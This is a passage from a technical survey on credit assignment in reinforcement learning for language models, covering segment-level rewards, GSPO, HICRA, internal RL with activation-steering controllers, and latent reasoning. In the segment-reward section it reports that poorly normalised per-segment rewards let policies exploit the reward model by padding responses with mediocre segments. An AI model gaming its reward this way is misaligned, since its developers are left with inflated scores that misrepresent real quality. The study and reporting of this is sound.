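| 83 (dialogue reply) | 0.014 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 203 (program) | 0.00003 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.000000000007 | 0.006 | 1 |

The gain disappears when the decay factor is 1, as the last column shows. The changes in the critic's prediction then cancel out, so PPO's basic advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at the current token. Chunking can only replace that prediction with an average of several.

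A small weight on the final reward does no harm if the critic is accurate. *TPPO* (2026) shows that at $\lambda = 0$ an action's advantage is the immediate change in the critic's prediction. If the prediction jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 at the decisive step in a proof, that step gets 0.5 of credit however far away the reward is. The decay hurts when the critic's prediction doesn't rise at that step. It can also prevent the critic from improving, because the critic's training targets contain the same decayed reward, as *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) points out.

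Researchers working on long solutions have therefore often changed $\lambda$ rather than grouping tokens. *VAPO* (2025) describes using 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 for their PPO baseline and found that 1 worked best. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero also got large improvements from plain PPO with no decay. However, the advantages are noisier without decay. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) offers a compromise in which the weight falls only at the boundaries between segments.

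It isn't clear how much of MA-RLHF's gain comes from reducing the decay, since all its listed PPO runs used $\lambda = 0.95$. One result fits this explanation well: on summarization, the highest reward came from treating the whole response as a single chunk, which removes the decay entirely. (GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred five-token chunks, so some of that extra reward may reflect flaws in the reward model.)

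Two other results fit this explanation less well. According to the table, long responses should benefit most, but human judges showed the clearest preference on summaries, the shortest task. RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with no critic and no decay, scored only 0.81 on summaries with the 2B model, about the same as PPO. Averaging the critic's predictions may also have helped by making them less noisy. Ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 1$ is the obvious missing experiment.

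### Giving each segment its own reward

MA-RLHF spreads one final reward over larger units. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, instead trained a reward model that scores each segment. A new segment starts wherever the language model's next-token prediction has high entropy, meaning the probability is spread over many possible tokens. People still compare only whole responses. The reward model learns which segments made a response better by fitting segment scores whose average agrees with those comparisons.

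The researchers then trained three models with PPO and compared different units. The table shows win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following.

| Unit that gets a reward | Phi3-mini (3.8B) | Phi3.1-mini (3.8B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.89 | 14.93 | 16.31 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 19.39 | 21.20 |
| Token | 27.82 | 22.48 | 23.84 |
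| Segment | 31.05 | 26.19 | 25.11 |

Training on segments worked best on all three models, but only with careful scaling of the rewards. Yin and colleagues estimated the mean and spread of segment rewards at each position in a response and used them to normalise each reward. Without normalisation, the score on Phi3-mini fell from 31.05 to 19.64, far below the result for whole-response rewards. Two simpler kinds of normalisation scored at most 20.30.

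One possible reason is that the reward model learns from the average of the segment scores while PPO maximises their sum, so a response can get a higher reward by adding mediocre segments. The three poorly scaled versions produced longer responses, at 2,420 to 2,551 characters compared with 2,257. A sentence-level version, which scored 25.56 on Phi3-mini, produced even longer ones. More frequent rewards can help, but they also give the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

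### Estimating the value of each segment

When a problem's answer can be checked, a method can measure a segment's contribution by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does. The PPO baseline in VinePPO already used $\lambda = 1$, so VinePPO's improvement over PPO cannot come from a shorter chain of actions.

The difference came from the quality of the value estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with averages over 256 continuations. The predictions came within 0.05 of those averages at most about 65% of the time, even though the critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is a standard sign that a critic is well trained. VinePPO's estimates, which used nine continuations, came that close 70% to 90% of the time. Toward the end of a solution, the critic became less accurate because the text was less like its training data, while sampling became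 more accurate because fewer outcomes remained possible. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that feeding the text back into a model can behave slightly differently from resuming the original computation, so even sampled estimates are exact only for the sampling procedure that produced them.

VinePPO divides solutions into steps with handwritten rules, using line breaks for school maths and punctuation or equals signs for harder problems. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, do not require a segment to be a meaningful step. They end a segment after every fifth token to which the model gave a low probability, reasoning that a solution is most likely to change direction at such tokens. They compute each segment's advantage as VinePPO does, but apply it only to the low-probability tokens.

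On GSM8K, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% with this method and 45.7% with GRPO. Much of the difference came from the filter for low-probability tokens, which raised GRPO to 53.6% without any segments. Segment-level credit added about 3 points when both methods used the filter and about 9 when neither did. Ending a segment after every two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than after every five, and ending one after every 100 was much worse.

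Sampling from every boundary takes too much compute for long solutions, so Guo and colleagues also built a version that branches into six continuations, then six more from each of those, and so on. All the branches serve as training data. They compared this version with GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The columns give the maximum length at test time.

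| Training method | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| GRPO | 62.0% | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Segment-level advantages | 73.6% | 82.8% | 84.8% |

The gap shrinks from almost 12 points at 2K to less than 1 at 32K. The model mostly learned to reach an answer in fewer tokens, which saves computation but is different from solving problems it couldn't solve before.

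### Clipping the whole response at once

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, went in the other direction and removed the token level from clipping. Their method, GSPO, gives every token in a response the same advantage, as GRPO does. But it replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, adjusted for length:

$$s(\theta) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y|}$$

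If every token has become 2% more likely, this ratio is 1.02 whether the response has 20 tokens or 2,000. GSPO's clipping range is much narrower than GRPO's, from about 0.0003 below 1 to about 0.0004 above 1, so GSPO would clip that response if its advantage were positive.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. Since the reward applies to the whole response, they regard corrections for individual tokens as noise. In their experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned more from the same amount of computation.

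GSPO was particularly useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. After one update to a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the parts that processed a given response had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed a workaround that recorded and replayed the old routes, but GSPO didn't. The Qwen team at Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models. In 2026, *ACLArena* used it at every stage of training agents on a sequence of tasks.

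GSPO may help because it ignores responses whose probability has already moved too far, rather than because it matches units. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) stopped weighting the update by the ratio and kept only the clipping. In this preliminary result, the training curves with and without the weighting mostly overlapped. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on GSPO with a softer limit and reports that this preserves more exploration in most settings.

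*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) tried a middle level between single tokens and whole responses by clipping segments that end at peaks in the model's uncertainty. On AIME 2025, which has 30 competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with HISPO was correct in 20 of 240 attempts (8.33%), eight per problem, compared with 14 (5.83%) for GSPO and 11 (4.58%) for GRPO. HISPO also gives more credit to uncertain segments, and the model's responses grew much longer during training. Lai-Dang and Shin acknowledge that their results don't show that segmentation caused the improvement.

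### Are any of these segments options?

*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an option as a start rule, a policy and a termination rule. It also describes two levels of learning, where the higher level learns which option to choose and the lower level learns to carry it out.

MA-RLHF meets the definition only formally. Its macro actions may start anywhere, they all follow the same policy, and a fixed rule ends them after the model has already written the text. There is nothing for a higher level to choose between. When the trained model answers a question, it uses no macro actions at all. The later methods differ in where they put the boundaries and in what the boundaries change:

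| Method | What ends a segment | What the segments change |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | Token count, grammar or perplexity | Critic and advantages |
| Yin and colleagues | High uncertainty about the next token | Rewards |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Line breaks and punctuation | Advantages |
| Guo and colleagues | A count of unlikely tokens, or of all tokens | Advantages |
| Zheng and colleagues | The end of the response | Clipping |
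| Lai-Dang and Shin | Peaks in uncertainty | Clipping and weight of the credit |

Rules that set segment boundaries by uncertainty respond to the model, but they aren't learned from reward as option-critic's termination rules are. Training therefore can't directly shorten the segments, so these methods avoid the collapse to single steps. None of the methods discussed here produces a separate skill that the model could reuse in another problem. They assign credit or limit updates at a coarser level than the token, and GSPO only limits updates.

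Researchers don't agree on where the boundaries should be, either. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) treats high-entropy tokens as the natural boundaries between reasoning steps. *GEAR* (2026) found that cutting by entropy often split coherent reasoning into fragments. It instead cuts where the model's predictions diverge from those of a version of itself that has extra guidance, and reports improvements over GRPO-based methods on eight maths and tool-use benchmarks. Arbitrary five-token chunks also worked well in MA-RLHF, so a better score is weak evidence that a method has found the real reasoning steps.

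Autoregressive models can support options in the full reinforcement learning sense. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trains reusable controllers that act on a model's internal activations and learn when to stop.

Boundaries are also less arbitrary when a model uses tools. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) assigns credit by segment in tool use, where a tool call gives the model new information. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats each complete turn as a macro action that includes the decision to end the turn. Because the model makes that decision, training can change when a turn ends, so the termination rule is learned. The method still uses a single policy for every turn, with no set of skills and no higher level that chooses among them.

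## Does a hierarchy of planning and execution appear by itself?

In most of the methods above, researchers decide where segments begin and end. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that a hierarchy also develops without anyone designing it. On their account, ordinary GRPO training first makes a model reliable at routine steps such as arithmetic and substitution, because a single slip can spoil a solution. After that, most further improvement comes from better strategy. If they are right, flat training produces something like a higher and a lower level within one policy.

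### How the researchers label planning

Testing this claim requires a way to tell planning from execution in the text. Wang and colleagues look for phrases that many different solutions share:

1. They collect phrases of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions.
2. They group phrases with similar meanings, so that different wordings of "let's try another way" count together.
3. They count how many solutions contain at least one phrase from each group, and keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions.

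Tokens inside these phrases count as planning tokens, and all others count as execution tokens. The idea is that strategic language appears in many kinds of solutions, while a step like "add 5 to both sides" is specific to a particular problem.

The published list contains "let's try a different angle" and "the key insight is", but also "so", "but", "now", "okay" and "we can", which are too short to come from a search for three- to five-word phrases. Frequency also can't separate a reusable strategy from a habit of style, since both appear in many solutions. The researchers got nearly the same curves after removing a random 30% of the phrases, so the results don't depend on a few particular entries. But the remaining 70% presumably had the same mixture of strategy and filler.

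### The evidence for two phases

For the first phase, the researchers tracked how confidently the model wrote execution tokens. Perplexity on these tokens fell sharply early in training and then levelled off. For the second phase, they measured the variety of planning phrases with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all planning phrases that are phrase $i$. With base-2 logarithms, a model that uses four phrases equally often has an entropy of 2, and one that uses eight equally often has an entropy of 3. In the Qwen models, this entropy rose steadily, along with accuracy and response length. The variety of the execution steps that followed a given planning phrase stayed about the same.

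Both measurements have other possible explanations. Low perplexity means the model is confident, but it can still be wrong. A model that alternates between "let me verify" and "let's double-check" has a higher phrase entropy than one that always writes the first, even if the two use the same strategy.

The phases also varied between models. Wang and colleagues report training curves for eight models, and in four of them the first phase was short or absent: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, and two vision-language models. They suggest that strong models already have the routine skills. Llama-3.1-8B-Base, by contrast, became more confident in routine steps but never moved on to exploring strategies, and its accuracy stalled and then declined. Because either phase can be missing, the theory is of little use for predicting how a new model will behave.

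Their analysis of errors is more direct evidence, because it doesn't use the phrase list. GPT-4o read failed solutions and picked the main cause of each failure. Strategic errors fell more than other errors in all the models they examined this way. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, however, the other errors did not fall at all, which doesn't fit well with the idea that training fixes routine steps first. The researchers' explanation is that better execution doesn't produce a correct answer while the plan is still wrong.

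### HICRA: extra credit for planning phrases

Wang and colleagues then built a training method on this idea, called hierarchy-aware credit assignment (HICRA). It starts from the GRPO advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation, and changes it for planning tokens only:

$$A^{\text{HICRA}} = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

An advantage of +1 becomes 1.2, and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.8. Planning phrases therefore get extra credit in correct answers and a smaller penalty in wrong ones. The researchers want this to encourage the model to explore strategies.

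HICRA also gives a small reward for writing phrases on the list, even when they make no difference to whether the answer is correct. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and suppose every answer contains "let me verify" once. Under GRPO, the phrase's total advantage is $2 \times 0.75 - 6 \times 0.25 = 0$. Under HICRA, it is $2 \times 0.90 - 6 \times 0.20 = 0.6$. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is correct, such a phrase gets an average bonus of $0.4\,p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the answers are correct.

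HICRA gives different advantages to tokens in the same response, so it can change training in a way that grouping tokens can't. But it adds no higher-level policy. The same network writes both the plan and the calculation, and nothing selects between plans.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on six maths tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero is the flat PPO system without decay mentioned earlier.

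| Model and training method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO | 68.5 | 60.0 | 96.2 | 88.5 | 50.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HICRA | 73.1 | 65.1 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 50.7 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 8.9 | 0.5 | 53.0 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HICRA | 8.3 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
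| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GRPO | 16.3 | 11.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 18.8 | 14.8 | 80.2 | 52.4 | 39.7 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, HICRA | 18.8 | 14.8 | 80.2 | 55.1 | 38.6 | 45.9 |

On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HICRA beat GRPO by about 5 points on each AIME test, or roughly one and a half of the 30 problems. Its other gains were small, and it scored slightly below GRPO on Olympiad. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it beat GRPO on all six tests, by 4.1 points on average. The Llama results were mixed. The researchers conclude that HICRA needs a model that can already carry out its plans.

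On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, HICRA beat GRPO on all six tests, but its scores on four of them were identical to Open-Reasoner-Zero's. Two separately trained models would rarely match on so many tests, so the table may contain a copying error. If the numbers are right, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a flat method, did about as well as HICRA on this model.

### Uncertain tokens as an alternative

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified important tokens without a list of phrases. It calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, and called the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy "forking" tokens. If a model is evenly split between "so" and "but", the entropy is 0.69 with natural logarithms, just above the paper's cutoff of 0.672. If it gives one token a probability of 99.9%, the entropy is about 0.008. More than half of the tokens in the sample had an entropy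 below 0.01. Typical forking tokens were "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the most predictable tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of formulas or code.

The researchers then trained models on the forking tokens alone, ignoring the other 80% in each update. Compared with training on every token, this raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six maths tests from 66.6 to 70.7. The gain was 3 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and only half a point for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on only the other 80% did much worse. The method also scored higher on a Llama model, but both versions of that model scored so low that the researchers found this result less convincing.

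These results support the idea that a few decisions matter far more than the rest, but they don't show that those decisions are plans. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that most planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. They consider this a flaw in the entropy measure, since many uncertain tokens are only choices of wording. But it also means that training on forking tokens mostly updates tokens that HICRA would label as execution, and this training still works well on large models.

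Most of the forks come from pretraining, and reinforcement learning changes what the model does at them. In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions with high entropy after training also had high entropy in the base model. This fits part of the argument by Wang, Xu and colleagues, who think the hierarchy comes from human solutions in the pretraining data.

### An independent comparison

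The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* repeats the two-phase claim and describes HICRA as significantly better than flat credit assignment, but tests neither claim. Zhao, Dou and colleagues (2026) reran HICRA in *STRIDE* as a baseline for their own method. The table gives average scores on the same six tests.

| Model | GRPO | HICRA | Forking tokens only | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.6 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 44.7 |
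| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.3 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 49.2 |

HICRA's advantage over GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base was 1.8 points here, less than half of the original 4.1. Training only on forking tokens did slightly better than HICRA on all three models. But the researchers were promoting a rival method, and they limited responses to 2,048 tokens, while the original experiments allowed at least 16,000. Such a short limit could easily put a method meant to encourage longer and more varied strategies at a disadvantage.

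Zhao and colleagues' criticism of HICRA is persuasive regardless of the scores. They found that many of the same reasoning words appeared about as often in wrong answers as in correct ones. STRIDE therefore compares correct and wrong answers to the same problem. If the model was uncertain when writing a phrase, STRIDE gives the phrase extra credit when it is more common in the correct answers and a penalty when it is more common in the wrong ones. Removing the comparison lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score from 44.7 to about 42. Each problem had only six answers, so the frequencies must be noisy, and a phrase can be common in correct answers without being the reason they are correct.

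Researchers disagree about whether important tokens should get more weight. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reduces the weight of the tokens that rank highest on its measure of counterfactual sensitivity, while keeping total credit the same.

### Which sentences change the answer?

A better test of whether plans control a solution is to change a plan and see what happens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this one sentence at a time. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they selected the continuations in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They measured the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers with and without it.

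Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier step, changed the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. But in a simpler test, where the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations mattered most. The two results are compatible because an answer can depend on a calculation that the model would almost always do once it had chosen the plan. We would expect this pattern if planning and execution were divided. However, the main analysis covered only 20 solutions to 10 problems, and the researchers chose those problems because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time.

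In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model replaced single tokens wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way raised average accuracy from 13.0% to 29.1%. Replacing 25% at random raised it only to 26.4%, so choosing the right positions mattered more than replacing many tokens.

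Planning words made up 1.9% of the small model's tokens but 33% of the replacements. This is the best support here for treating planning words as special, though two-thirds of the replacements were other words. Because a stronger model made the decisions, the experiment also doesn't show how a model learns to make them itself.

### A higher level or a style of writing?

A written plan can work like the goal in a goal-conditioned policy, because it stays in the context until the model writes "this isn't working" and chooses something else. The sentence experiments suggest that some plans control what the model writes next. Counting phrases like "let me verify" can't show this, because a model can write them without verifying anything.

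d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, give a reason for doubt. Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret "aha moments", in which a model stops and changes its approach, as signs that it has discovered a new strategy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had GPT-4o look for such changes in more than a million solutions written during GRPO training. Only 6.3% of the solutions contained one, and the share did not grow as training went on. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, solutions with a change of strategy were correct 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. Hard problems might cause both the changes and the failures, but a gap of about 8 points remained after the researchers controlled for the problem.

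The models in that study were small, and training improved their maths scores by only 4 to 8 points, so they may not have reached the stage at which strategies improve. Changing course can also sometimes help. When the researchers prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider in a second attempt, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

An explicit higher-level choice is easier to test than a phrase. In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) sorted reasoning steps into a few types and used supervised training to teach the model to write a special token before each step to mark its type. As a control, they put the same generic tokens before every step, which gives the model extra computation but no plan. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, average accuracy was 34.9% without extra tokens, 35.5% with generic ones and 37.8% with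 the best planning tokens. With the smaller Phi 1.5, generic tokens produced nearly all of the gain. A similar control for HICRA would give the same bonus to equally common phrases that have nothing to do with strategy.

Phrase lists can also miss planning that a model never writes down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found internal features that represent a noun the model has not yet written and thereby affect its choice between "a" and "an". These features were more common in larger models.

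## Can the higher level live in a model's activations?

If some of a model's planning never appears in its text, a training method could try to act on that planning directly. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google do this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. Their method, internal RL, uses reinforcement learning to choose vectors that steer a model's activations, and each vector can stay active for many steps. Internal RL fits the original definition of an option much better than MA-RLHF's macro actions do.

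### How internal RL works

The researchers first train a sequence model on recordings of expert agents moving through a small world. The recordings contain observations and actions but no rewards or goal labels. The model learns to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token.

Inferring the expert's current subgoal helps the model predict well, and the model does this to some extent. On one of the two tasks, a linear classifier could read the subgoal from the activations with about 50% accuracy from the middle layers onward, up from 30% in the early layers.

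A linear adjustment near the middle of the model can also set the subgoal. If $e_t$ is the activation vector at step $t$, the adjustment is

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t e_t$$

where $U_t$ is a matrix called a controller. Using subgoal labels, the researchers trained one controller per subgoal. Switching these on in the right order solved longer tasks than any in the training data.

The next stage does without labels. The researchers freeze the model and add a second network, the metacontroller, which has to discover the subgoals itself. At each step it proposes a code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers, and a learned switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 decides whether to adopt it:

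$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

At 0 the old code stays, and at 1 the new one replaces it. A decoder then turns the code into a controller.

During this stage, the part that proposes codes uses the whole recording, including steps after the current one. An expert walking to the red cell may start with the same moves as one walking to the green cell, so its goal is often clear only from its later moves. The switch uses only past steps, so it still works when the agent acts by itself.

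The metacontroller learns by minimising

$$\sum_t \left\{ -\log p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right) \right\}$$

The first term is the error in predicting the expert's action $a_t$ from the observations and codes so far. The second penalises proposed codes that differ from random noise, where $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and variance of the proposed code. An informative new code therefore incurs a penalty, while keeping an old one does not. This discourages switching somewhat, as option-critic's deliberation cost does, although the formula has no term for the number of switches. After training, the switch was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it fired almost exactly when the expert changed subgoal.

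In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains only a new policy, which takes over proposing codes with access only to the past. The policy picks a code, the frozen model acts under that code until the switch fires, and the policy picks again. The code selects an option, the steered model is the option's policy, and the switch is its termination rule.

### The grid world and the ant

In the first test, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid had to step on coloured cells in a set order. The training recordings covered routes of six cells, made of three fixed pairs, and the test route had twelve cells. In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" had to visit four colours in order by controlling the torque at eight joints. Its training recordings covered routes with three colours.

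Both test routes also joined subgoals in ways that never occurred in the recordings. If the recorded ant went from colour 0 to colour 2 or 3 but never to colour 1, the test required it to go from 0 to 1. Stepping on a wrong colour ended the episode, and the only reward was 1, for completing the whole route.

A pretrained model that sampled one action at a time had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success. Each method got about a million episodes, so a flat agent could expect about one reward in the whole run. Choosing subgoals makes the search much smaller. If each code selected one of the grid's four pairs at random and without error, the right sequence of six would come up once in 4,096 attempts on average.

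| Method | Success early in training | Learned the tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-style training on single actions | About one in a million | No |
| Internal RL | High compared with the other methods | Yes |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | Also high | No |
| Internal RL after training both networks jointly | Close to zero | No |
| CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method | Close to zero | No |

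The version with a new code at every step had some successes but did not learn from them, which suggests that holding a code helps with credit assignment as well as exploration. This evidence is imperfect because the metacontroller also had to switch codes at every step while it was learning, which may have made its codes worse. In the robot experiments by Nachum and colleagues, by contrast, most of the benefit came from exploration.

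### Why the base model had to stay frozen

When the researchers trained the base model and the metacontroller together, the switch usually fired only once, at the start, so a single code controlled the whole episode. Learned options are known to degenerate in this way.

To find out why, the researchers varied the penalty $\alpha$ and compared how much information the codes carried with how well the model predicted actions. With a frozen model, there was a point where slightly more information made the predictions much better, and at that point the switches matched the subgoals. Many different penalties therefore led to the same useful solution. With joint training, there was no such jump.

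A likely explanation is that a frozen model responds only to the kinds of instruction it already represents, such as "go to blue", so the metacontroller has to send a new instruction each time the expert changes direction. A model that is still learning can learn a private code in which the first message describes the entire route.

The ant experiment is a better test of freezing than the grid experiment because its joint training started from the pretrained model. On the grid, joint training started both networks from random weights, so the comparison removed pretraining as well as freezing.

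### How fewer decisions make learning less noisy

Suppose the policy's average choice of code in state $s_m$ is $\mu(s_m)$, and it actually tries $\mu(s_m) + \epsilon_m$, where $\epsilon_m$ is random. If the episode makes $M$ such choices and earns a final reward $r$, internal RL changes the policy along

$$r \sum_{m=1}^{M} \epsilon_m \nabla \mu(s_m)$$

After a success, the average moves toward the codes the agent happened to try. One could instead reinforce the individual actions and pass the gradient back through the frozen model to the same policy:

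$$r \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big( \sum_{t \in m} \nabla_{z} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_m) \Big) \nabla \mu(s_m)$$

The inner sum runs over every action taken under code $z_m$, and each action adds noise. An ant episode can last 500 steps with eight torques per step, but the route needs only about four codes. Kobayashi and colleagues show that when a single code is held throughout an episode, the variance of the second estimate grows with the number of steps, while the variance of the first does not. But the second estimate contains more detail about how a code affects each action, so internal RL has the advantage only when the codes are compact and last a long time.

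Internal RL reduces noise in the update by making the code a separate random choice and treating the randomness of the actions as part of the environment. Grouping tokens into chunks doesn't reduce noise this way, because all the tokens' randomness stays in the update.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers trained these small models, with six or eight layers and 256-dimensional activations, from scratch on movement tasks. The tasks were built from reusable subgoals, and the test required the same subgoals as the training data. The experiments show that internal RL can find and use such a structure when one exists, but not that a language model's activations contain similar options for writing proofs or answering questions.

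The codes were also less reliable than the neat switching suggests. When the researchers inserted a "go to blue" code partway through an ant episode, the ant's success rate in reaching its target rose from 23% to 36%. For a transition missing from the training data, it rose from 10% to 24%. The codes came from noisy random runs, which may have lowered these rates.

The need for clean data could be a bigger obstacle for language, because human text is full of digressions and errors. Mistakes in the demonstrations did little harm to the base model, but the metacontroller found better codes when the demonstrations were close to optimal. The researchers also chose the penalty $\alpha$ by how well the later reinforcement learning went, so the discovery of subgoals was not entirely independent of the test reward.

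### Latent actions for language models

The most similar method on a full-sized language model replaces each token choice with a choice among a few learned codes, or latent actions. Jia and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with CoLA. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that converse about images.

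The training resembles internal RL. One module uses the next token to assign one of 128 codes to the current step. A second module, called the world model, learns to predict the token from the code and the preceding text. A policy then learns to choose the code without access to the next token. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy while the world model stays frozen.

Training on latent actions scored 4% higher than training on tokens, averaged across two conversation tasks and four reinforcement learning algorithms, with a language model as the judge. The latent system also had extra modules trained on a large amount of additional images and text, so the smaller set of actions may not explain the whole improvement.

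Li, Lang and colleagues motivate the method by the size of the search space. With 152,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{1036}$ possible 200-token responses, compared with about $10^{421}$ sequences of 200 codes when there are 128 possible codes. This comparison overstates the benefit, because a pretrained model already gives nearly all its probability to a few tokens at each step. The latent actions change what the model chooses between, but they don't provide temporal abstraction, because the policy picks a new code for every token and a 200-token answer still takes 200 decisions. In internal RL, the version that switched at every step failed.

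*Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) describes a way to learn discrete steering codes and connects them to a theory of combining sub-policies over time. It trains the codes jointly with the language model. Joint training failed in internal RL, but this method finds the codes by search and uses a different objective, so that result may not apply here.

### Options as hidden reasoning steps

Other researchers use latent codes in place of written reasoning. In *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their codes options. During training, an encoder reads a problem with its written solution and answer and picks a sequence of codes from a set of six. The model learns to reconstruct the solution and answer from the problem and these codes. It also learns to predict the codes from the problem alone, which is all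 it has at test time.

The table shows the percentage of problems that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved.

| Training | GSM8K-Aug | GSM8K-Aug-NL | CommonSense | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 60.8 | 55.1 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 15.8 | 99.3 |
| Latent options | 37.5 | 43.8 | 78.1 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 62.5 |
| Answers only | 28.7 | 28.7 | 74.9 | 44.1 | 6.8 | 69.2 |

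Latent options did best on CommonSense, a test of multi-step logical reasoning, although training on answers alone came within about 3 points. On SVAMP and MultiArith, two sets of arithmetic word problems, they did worse than training on answers alone. The paper describes 15.6 as the best score on GSM-Hard, but written reasoning scored 15.8.

This experiment used only supervised training. Li, Zhang and colleagues developed a reinforcement learning algorithm for options and tested it on simulated robots, but did not apply it to the language model. They also prove that an abstract problem keeps the best solution of the original one if the abstraction preserves rewards and the transitions between states. The language experiment does not show that the six learned codes meet that condition.

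### Reinforcement learning on latent reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, it picks a token at each step and takes that token as its next input. Latent reasoning feeds back a vector of activations instead. Coconut, an early latent reasoning method, always produces the same vector from the same context, so reinforcement learning has nothing to explore.

*Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) addresses this with ATP-Latent. The model predicts a mean and a spread for each latent vector and samples from that distribution. A stop rule determines when the model ends its hidden reasoning and writes the answer. A separate decoder translates the vectors into equations that people can read, though these may not be enough for oversight.

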